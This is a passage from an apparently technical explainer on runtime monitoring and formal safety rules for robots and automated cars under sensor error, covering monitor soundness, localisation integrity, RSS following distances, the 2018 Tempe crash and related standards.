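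Suppose people stand still, genuine readings are correct, and the attacker can falsify at most three readings per run. If the robot advances only after four "clear" readings in a row, at least one of them is genuine, so it never drives towards a person. The attacker can also raise false alarms, each of which uses up one step and cancels at most three "clear" readings, so three false alarms delay the robot by at most 12 steps. A plan with 12 spare steps therefore satisfies both the distance rule and the delivery deadline. If the attacker can falsify every reading, the robot can guarantee the distance rule only by never moving, so it can't make the delivery.

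## Can a robot tell during operation whether its requirements hold?

A monitor is a program that reads the observations during a run and reports whether a specification holds, fails, or is undecided. The robot's software can then respond, for example by slowing down. A safety filter, by contrast, changes the robot's commands but doesn't report whether the robot is meeting its requirements.

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor often has to report "undecided" because the run isn't over. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that must finish calibrating within 500 milliseconds. If it finishes at 400, the requirement holds whatever happens next. If it hasn't finished by 350, it may still meet or miss the deadline.

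A monitor may also return "undecided" because of measurement error. Suppose the warehouse robot's distance sensor is never off by more than 0.1 m. A reading of at least 0.6 m then shows that the person is far enough away, and a reading below 0.4 m shows that the person is too close. Any reading in between is undecided. If the errors have no firm limit, the monitor has to use a statistical bound, such as one from conformal prediction, and its verdicts are only as reliable as that bound.

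A monitor is sound if it reports "holds" or "fails" only when that verdict is correct for every trajectory that fits the readings. A monitor that always reports "undecided" is sound but useless. A monitor is complete if it gives a definite verdict whenever the verdict would be the same for all of those trajectories. Fränzle and colleagues point out that monitors based on the STL robustness value are sound and fast but not complete, because that value can understate how much error a verdict tolerates.

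### Offset and noise

A better description of the sensor's errors can settle cases that would otherwise be undecided. *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2022) divides each error into an unknown, constant offset and noise that varies from one reading to the next. Sensor data sheets often list limits for both, using the ISO 5725 terms "trueness" and "precision".

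Suppose the robot must back away from a person by at least 1 m. The sensor reads 5.0 m before the move and 6.2 m after it.

- If each reading can be off by up to 0.55 m independently, the first distance is between 4.45 and 5.55 m and the second between 5.65 and 6.75 m. The true increase is between 0.1 and 2.3 m, so the verdict is "undecided".
- If the error consists of an offset of up to 0.5 m and noise of up to 0.05 m, the range for each distance is the same as before. But the offset cancels out when we subtract one reading from the other. The true increase is between 1.1 and 1.3 m, so the requirement holds.

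A monitor that first estimates each distance as well as possible, and only then checks the formula, would miss this.

The same reasoning can prove a violation. Suppose the robot must stay between 2 and 5 m from a wall, and its sensor has a fixed offset of up to 0.5 m and noise of up to 0.5 m in either direction. It reads 5.7 m and later 1.4 m. Each reading on its own could come from a permitted position. But if the robot was in the permitted zone at the first reading, the sensor read at least 0.7 m too long, so the offset is at least +0.2 m. If it was in the zone at the second, the sensor read at least 0.6 m too short, so the offset is at most −0.1 m. The offset can't satisfy both conditions, so the robot was outside the zone for at least one of the readings, although they don't show which.

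To find such contradictions automatically, the software represents the offset, each noise term and each true value as unknowns in a set of constraints. A solver then checks whether the requirement could be true given the readings, and whether it could be false. If only one is possible, that is the verdict. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that this monitor is sound and complete for STL formulas with finite time limits and linear conditions. (They call it "conclusive" and use "complete" for any monitor that always gives an answer.)

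Checking such a formula takes polynomial time when readings are exact. Measurement error makes the problem NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. However, the proof uses uninformative readings, in which every quantity reads 0 and could equally be positive or negative. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore expect real cases to be easier. A small example with five time steps took 9.4 milliseconds.

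Fränzle and colleagues apply the same idea to signal delays, which consist of a constant latency and a varying jitter. Suppose a brake must engage within the first 10 milliseconds and must not release within the first 20. The monitor receives the "engaged" signal at 17.3 milliseconds and the "released" signal at 27.1. The brake engaged in time only if the first signal took at least 7.3 milliseconds to arrive, and it released late enough only if the second took at most 7.1. If the jitter is less than 0.2 milliseconds, these conditions can't both hold, so the requirement fails whatever the latency.

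### Monitoring under assumptions

A robot can use knowledge of how the system behaves to fill gaps in its sensor readings. Suppose people in the warehouse stand still and the robot gets at most 0.1 m closer to them per step. If the sensor reads 0.9 m at step 10, with an error of up to 0.1 m, the true distance is at least 0.8 m. By step 12, the distance is still at least 0.6 m, even if the sensor returns nothing in the meantime.

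*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) uses assumptions to monitor events that no sensor can detect. Its main example has abstract events, but we can apply it to a robot's motor. The motor must have a cooling pause within the first 10 seconds and must not overheat in the first 20. We assume that it can't overheat in the 10 seconds after a pause. If it pauses at 0 and 10 seconds, the monitor can report at 10 seconds that the requirement holds, even if the robot has no temperature sensor.

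This method adds a fourth verdict, "out of model", for observations that contradict the assumption. A broken assumption therefore doesn't make the specification true by default, as it would in reactive synthesis. But the monitor can report a broken assumption only if the observations contradict it. If the motor overheats five seconds after a pause and nothing measures its temperature, the verdict is still "holds".

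### Symbolic monitoring and memory

Many monitors represent uncertain values as ranges, which can overstate the uncertainty. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, consider a monitor that checks whether a processor's last three load readings add up to at most 15. The first reading is missing but must be between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. After three readings, the running total is between 10 and 14. To update it, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts the missing reading. With ranges, the result is between 12 and 20, so the verdict is "undecided". A symbolic monitor represents the missing reading as x and calculates x + 9 + 7 − x = 16, so the requirement fails.

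However, each missing reading adds another unknown to store. Kallwies and colleagues call a monitor "perfect" if it can derive every conclusion about the present that the full record supports. They prove that a perfect monitor needs only a constant amount of memory if all its values are true or false, or if they are all real numbers related by linear equations.

Constant memory isn't always enough when a specification combines the two. In one counterexample, an unknown input between 0 and 1 arrives at each step. One variable adds up the inputs, while another doubles its previous value and then adds the new input. After n inputs, the possible pairs of values form a polygon with 2n sides. A later comparison could depend on any of these sides, so a perfect monitor has to store them all. A monitor with constant memory can store a simpler, larger shape instead. It is still sound, but it reports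 "undecided" more often.

In a test on heartbeat recordings, the range-based monitor couldn't recover after a short gap in the data, but the symbolic one could. In a test on car emissions, both reached the same final verdicts, so the symbolic monitor's extra precision doesn't always matter.

*Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a warehouse robot that works out its position by adding up its measured movements. Each measurement has a shared calibration error of up to 0.9 units and separate noise of up to 0.1. If the robot makes three moves forward and three back, the calibration errors cancel out and its position is uncertain by only 0.6 units, whereas adding up the error ranges of the six measurements gives 6 units. The monitor needs only constant memory because it counts the moves instead of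 storing a noise term for each one.

To avoid "undecided" verdicts, the monitor raises an alarm only if more than 65% of the possible range is beyond the limit. This makes it unsound, because it can miss violations. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people and its sensor error is up to 0.1 m, a reading of 0.48 m means that a person is between 0.38 and 0.58 m away. Only 60% of that range is below 0.5 m, so the rule would raise no alarm, even though the person may be too close. The 65% isn't a probability, because nothing is known about which part of the range is more likely.

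The paper also describes an offline version that analyses the whole record after the run. In one example, it proves that the robot left its permitted area, which the online version missed. But it is too slow for use during operation. On a record of about 5,500 events from a car journey, the solver hadn't finished after an hour.

### Requirements that no monitor can settle

Some requirements can stay undecided forever, even with perfect sensors. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) study which formulas a monitor can settle in metric temporal logic (LTL with time limits on its operators). They ask separately whether a monitor can confirm every run that satisfies a formula and whether it can detect every run that violates it.

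| Requirement | Can confirm | Can detect a violation |
|---|---|---|
| F delivered | Yes | No |
| G ¬near | No | Yes |
| G (request ⇒ F delivered) | No | No |
| G (request ⇒ F[0,20] delivered) | No | Yes |
| F[0,100] delivered | Yes | Yes |

A robot cannot confirm during operation that the third requirement holds, because even after a delivery, a later request might go unanswered. It also cannot detect a violation, however long it waits, because the delivery might still come. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable.

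Amara and colleagues prove a rule for formulas of any depth, once they are rewritten using only "until", "not" and "and". The rule depends on how many negations apply to each "until" that has no time limit. A monitor can confirm the formula if every count is even, and can detect violations if every count is odd. For example, G ¬near becomes ¬(*true* U near), where one negation applies to the "until", so a monitor can detect violations. In the third requirement, one negation applies to the outer "until" and two to the inner one, so the rule doesn't establish that a monitor can do either.

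These results assume that the monitor observes events exactly. Suppose a person stands 0.45 m from the warehouse robot and its sensor always reads 0.05 m too long. If the monitor allows for errors of up to 0.1 m, it can't determine from readings of 0.50 m whether the requirement holds, so it never detects the violation.

### Navigation integrity

A robot that uses a map must also monitor its estimate of its own position. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) traces the standard approach, called integrity, to satellite navigation in aviation. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, explain the main terms:

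- The **alert limit** is the largest position error that the task can tolerate.
- The **time-to-alert** is the longest permitted delay between the error passing the alert limit and an effective warning.
- The **integrity risk** is the probability that the error passes the alert limit and no effective warning arrives in time.

The software can't observe the actual error, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed undetected only with a very small, specified probability. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the robot must not rely on its position estimate. For example, a robot driving 0.5 m from the edge of a loading dock has an alert limit of 0.5 m. It may continue with a protection level of 0.3 m but not with one of 0.7 m, even if its actual error is only 2 cm.

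The aviation methods need changes before a ground robot can use them. *A New Navigation Safety Methodology for Co Robotic Passenger Vehicles* notes that satellite signals alone aren't enough, that the risk is continuous instead of peaking at landing, and that the availability of measurements is hard to predict.

Abdul Hafez, Duenas Arana and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Robot Localization Safety*, adapted integrity monitoring to robots that find their position from landmarks. Their main concern is faults, which are rare errors that a bell curve doesn't describe, such as mistaking one lamp post for another. Their method, solution separation, works as follows:

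1. Estimate the position from all the measurements.
2. For each possible fault, estimate the position again without the suspect measurements.
3. Raise an alarm if the two estimates differ by more than a threshold T.

If the suspect measurements are the faulty ones, the second estimate is free of the fault. Without an alarm, the two estimates differ by at most T, so the first estimate's error can exceed the alert limit l only if the second estimate's error exceeds l − T. If the second estimate has a standard deviation of σ, the probability of this is at most 2Φ((T − l)/σ). With l = 0.5 m, T = 0.2 m and σ = 0.06 m, this is about 6 in 10 million. If the fault has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it adds about 6 in 10 billion to the integrity risk. The software adds up the risks from all possible faults and from normal errors.

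The team tested this on data from a car driving around a university campus. The car located itself using satellite positioning, motion sensors, and laser scanners that detected lamp posts and tree trunks. The alert limit was 0.5 m to either side, the assumed fault probability was 1 in 1,000 for each landmark or satellite measurement, and the integrity risk had to stay below 1 in 10 million. The calculated risk was below that threshold 92% of the time with solution separation, but only 85% of the time with an older method that tests how well all the measurements agree overall. Both methods were applied to the same drive, so the older one would have made the car stop relying on its position more often only because its risk estimate was more cautious.

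The 92% figure measures how often the car could have continued, not how often its position estimate was correct. A test drive can't confirm a risk of 1 in 10 million, since that would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure. The calculated risk depends on assumptions, which Yan and colleagues list as the size of normal errors, how errors depend on one another, which faults are possible, and how likely they are. If two sensors share a source of error and the model treats them as independent, the calculated risk can be much too low even when the robot's position estimate is accurate.

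### What to do when the verdict is "undecided"

A designer has to decide in advance how the robot responds to uncertainty. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on locating vehicles in road tunnels, proposes three modes. The system is in "nominal" mode if the protection level is within the alert limit and all checks pass. It is in "degraded" mode if the protection level is too high or the sensors provide too little information. It switches to "fallback" if the error bound is invalid, for example because the timing is wrong or the system may be tracking the wrong vehicle. The paper leaves open how to calculate a reliable protection level.

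For the warehouse robot, the easiest response is to take another reading. Suppose the first reading is 0.55 m with an error of up to 0.1 m, so the person is between 0.45 and 0.65 m away. If the error is all noise and a second reading is 0.65 m, the person is between 0.55 and 0.65 m away, and the distance rule holds. But if the error consists of an offset of up to 0.08 m and noise of up to 0.02 m, repeated readings can't make the range narrower than 0.16 m. A second sensor with its own offset would help more.

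Slowing down gives the robot more readings per metre and shortens its stopping distance. Halving its speed cuts that distance to a quarter.

If the verdict is still "undecided", the robot can stop, but this isn't always safe. A self-balancing robot falls over if its motors stop. A robot that stops in a forklift lane may cause a collision, and one that stops in a fire exit may trap people. Stopping may not resolve the uncertainty either. If the robot is unsure of its position because it can see few landmarks, it will see the same few while it stands still.

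The designer can instead mark refuges, places where the robot may safely wait, and add a requirement such as

G (undecided ⇒ F[0,5] (resolved ∨ refuge)).

This means that within five steps of an "undecided" verdict, the robot must either get a definite verdict or be in a refuge. The robot knows the verdict exactly because its own software produces it, but it may be wrong about whether it has reached the refuge. If its position estimate can be off by 0.5 m, it should aim for a point at least 0.5 m inside the refuge's edge, after allowing for its own size. It also has to plan ahead, as it does for charging, by entering an aisle only if it could still reach a refuge from every position it might be in.

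## How do formal driving rules allow for perception error?

A car in fast traffic has fewer safe options than the warehouse robot, which can usually slow down or wait when it is unsure. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a busy highway. Nothing it does can rule out another driver hitting it, so only a car that never leaves the car park could satisfy the rule "never be in an accident".

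The three researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose a weaker requirement, which is that the car must never cause an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
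- Don't insist on your right of way if another driver ignores it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

### The safe following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap based on the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the rear car's response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, b_min the minimum braking it then applies, and b_max the maximum braking assumed of the front car.

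1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. It then travels another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) before it stops.
3. The front car travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops.
4. The gap must cover the difference: d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max), or zero if this is negative.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

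Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake by at least b_min once its response time is over, until it stops or the gap is safe again. It can't hit the front car while the gap is safe, and the formula makes d large enough for this braking to prevent a collision each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms that the rear car never hits the front one, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions. With several cars nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest.

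The proof depends on the assumed values. The safe distance is 48 m if the front car can brake at 10 m/s², and 68 m if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because very cautious ones would keep traffic from flowing normally.

The same method covers pedestrians. For a person standing in a residential street, it gives a distance of 0.5 m, assuming a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives roughly 15 m, but the formula gives only about 5 m with the same values.

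The visibility rule requires a car to allow for road users it can't see, but only those moving at a reasonable speed. Without this limit, a car could never pull out past a building, since a hidden car might always be approaching fast enough to hit it. But if a child runs out from behind a parked car faster than the assumed limit, a car that has followed every rule may still hit the child.

### Adding a margin for measurement error

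The formula treats both speeds as exact. If each can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, then in the worst case the rear car is travelling at 20.5 m/s and the front car at 19.5 m/s, and the safe distance rises from 43 m to 47 m. Most of the increase comes from the rear car's speed, where an error of 0.1 m/s adds about 0.6 m, compared with 0.25 m for the same error in the front car's speed. If the measured gap can also be 5% too long, it must be at least 50 m.

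Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't add such a margin. They argue that a car that drives comfortably usually stays far from the limit, so ordinary measurement errors are unlikely to be dangerous. This is plausible for an error equivalent to 4 m, but the proof doesn't require a comfortable driving style.

*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the true safe distance is longer than the one the car uses. If the two speed errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s, a 5% limit requires about 46 m in the example.

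*VLM-CASE* (2026) adds a margin that grows as visibility falls:

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here v is the car's speed, o is a visibility score from 0 to 1, and d₀, τ and α are constants. With d₀ = 2 m, τ = 0.5 s and α = 1, a car travelling at 20 m/s at a visibility of 0.5 would add 6 m. The margin is zero in perfect visibility. The formula makes the car more cautious, but it contains no bound on the perception error, so it doesn't guarantee that the margin is large enough. None of these margins helps if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

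### The argument from three sensor systems

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat missed objects separately, distinguishing a safety-critical miss, where the car fails to recognise a dangerous situation, from a safety-critical ghost, where it detects a danger that isn't there. Ghosts matter because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The target is at most one such mistake in a billion hours, and checking this directly would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

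One proposal uses three separately engineered systems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each system decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

The car then misses a danger only if at least two of the three systems miss it. If each system misses with probability p per hour and the misses are independent, a given pair misses together with probability p². The paper allows for some dependence by assuming only that this probability is at most cp². There are three pairs, so the chance that the car misses a danger is at most 3cp² per hour. Adding the same bound for ghosts gives 6cp². With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, this is 0.6 mistakes per billion hours. Each system therefore needs on the order of 100,000 hours of test data instead of a billion.

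The result is very sensitive to c. Suppose one system misses a danger. The table shows how the bound depends on the chance that a given second system misses it too, if ghosts have the same c:

| Chance that the second system also fails | c | Bound per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (independent) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 600 |

To meet the target, the second system must fail in no more than about 1 in 60,000 of the cases where the first one fails. Testing the systems separately can't establish this. Testing them together would record a miss by the first system only about once every 100,000 hours, and the test would need tens of thousands of these misses. The saving in test data therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption.

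The case for the assumption is that the sensors fail in physically different ways. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog, whereas lidar may detect objects that aren't there. This is a good reason to expect few shared errors from weather. It is less convincing for errors that don't originate in the sensors, such as those caused by training all three systems on data that lacks the same kind of pedestrian.

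### Rules for an imprecise view of the road

Czarnecki points out in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* that the RSS following distance assumes perfect perception. *PURSS* (2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, extends RSS to imperfect perception. The software replaces each measured value with a range and each uncertain class with a broader one, so "pedestrian or cyclist" might become "road user". It permits an action only if the action is safe in every situation consistent with these ranges and classes. The conformal shield for the taxiing aircraft follows the same principle.

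The required confidence can differ from one fact to another. In Czarnecki's example, the chance of error can be at most one in a billion when judging whether something is blocking the lane, but up to one in 10,000 when judging whether it is a moving vehicle or a stationary object. For moving vehicles, the distance must also be accurate to 25 cm and the speed to 0.5 m/s. In the 20 m/s case, a car that can rely on these figures needs a measured gap of about 45 m. If it has to be right to one in a billion, it can rely only on the fact that something is blocking the lane, so it must allow for a stationary object. That requires a gap of 68 m, before adding anything for error in the distance.

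Czarnecki concluded that machine learning could not yet be assured to the level needed for collision avoidance, and that RSS already made automated cars more cautious than human drivers, for example when merging.

This approach also helps identify which perception errors matter. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) treats an error as a potential safety risk if it leads the car to classify an action as safe when the correct description would rule it out. Mistaking a van for a lorry at the same speed and distance may not change which actions are safe. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly counts a missed object as safety-critical if it is closer than the RSS safe distance. In the example above, missing the front car would be critical at 40 m but not at 60 m.

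Designers may be able to use software to adapt rules for perception error instead of rewriting every rule by hand. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) starts with a controller that assumes perfect sensing, written in the modelling language Event-B. The software adds a specified amount of uncertainty to the model, which may make the controller unsafe, and then changes the controller to make it safe again. Designers can also use it to compare different levels of sensor error.

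### Traffic law in temporal logic

RSS covers only part of what a driver must do. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German rules for dual carriageways into LTL. Each rule has the form G (premise ⇒ conclusion), and exceptions become extra conditions in the premise. For example, "keep right, except in dense traffic" becomes G (¬dense ⇒ right_lane), and the full rule adds conditions for the other exceptions.

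The law on following distance requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely behind the vehicle in front "even if it suddenly slows down or stops". In simplified form, this is

G (behind ⇒ safe_distance).

The formula is simple, but *safe_distance* is hard to define. Esterle and colleagues note that the law doesn't define the hardest braking a driver has to expect, which may also depend on the road surface. "Suddenly stops" could mean that the front car brakes hard, which requires 43 m in the earlier example, or that it stops dead in a collision, which requires 68 m. The law also says that drivers must keep this distance "as a rule", but doesn't list the exceptions.

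Some rules conflict. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others in one at a time. The law doesn't make this "zipper merge" an exception to right of way, and courts often divide the blame after a crash. A formula can't resolve the conflict without a legal decision about which rule takes priority, which a rulebook would then record.

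The analysis omits limited visibility, and its formulas, like the warehouse robot's, depend on correct labels. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* lists later translations of motorway and junction rules, as well as a language-model system that translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 20 m/s. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 m away, and reported no sensor failures. But it never classified her as a pedestrian:

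| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
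| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane.

The system needed a requirement to allow for people who cross the road away from a crossing, whom the NTSB found its design did not consider. It would also have helped to require that the system keep an object's history when its classification changes. Uber added this requirement after the crash. Under the PURSS approach, the software could have kept the broader class "vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian" and allowed only actions that were safe for all three.

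Uber's software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which the RSS analysis calls ghosts. After the delay, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits. The design didn't permit hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so the software only planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph (17 m/s). Within the same braking limits, a car at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop, so it could have avoided her if it had started to brake 2.1 seconds before impact.

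The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road while she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

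The crash also shows a limit of the argument from three sensor systems. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, but they all fed the same software for classifying objects and predicting their paths. RSS requires each system to judge the danger separately, and extra sensors don't protect against a fault in software they all share.

### What the standards require

IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a car's safety model must take into account. RSS depends on assumptions of this kind, such as how hard the car in front might brake. IEEE's Working Group for ADS Behavioral Safety, which wrote the standard, says that perception errors are outside its scope. They are also outside the scope of an amendment, 2846a-2025, which the group lists as awaiting publication. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose and check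 values for the assumptions.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does cover perception. It gives guidance on avoiding unreasonable risk from an inadequate specification and from components that don't perform well enough even though nothing has broken. Both were present in Tempe, where the design didn't consider pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk and the software couldn't classify one correctly. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults. The 2022 edition is still current, and a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

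UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The second edition revised the requirements for sensors and for tracking objects. The third and latest edition added self-driving lorries, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that no human supervises the driving, so a safety case can't rely, as Uber did, on an operator to brake in an emergency.

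A safety case has to connect the perception system's performance to the risk of a crash. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier safety cases left out this connection. One published template, for example, included a claim about crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector recognised traffic lights in 87% of images, but did not show how the detection rate affected the crash rate.

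Their method describes each danger as a driving situation combined with a pattern of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Missing an object in a single image is usually harmless, so a pattern might be "misses an object within 20 m in at least 30% of images". Suppose a car waits to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle once every 10 hours. If the detector misses that vehicle for long enough to cause a crash in one case in a million, this pattern alone causes one crash per 10 million hours. To meet the RSS target of one per billion hours, the detector could fail in this way in at most one case in 100 million. A tester can measure how often each pattern occurs in recorded drives, but the estimate of total risk is correct only if the designer has thought of every dangerous pattern.
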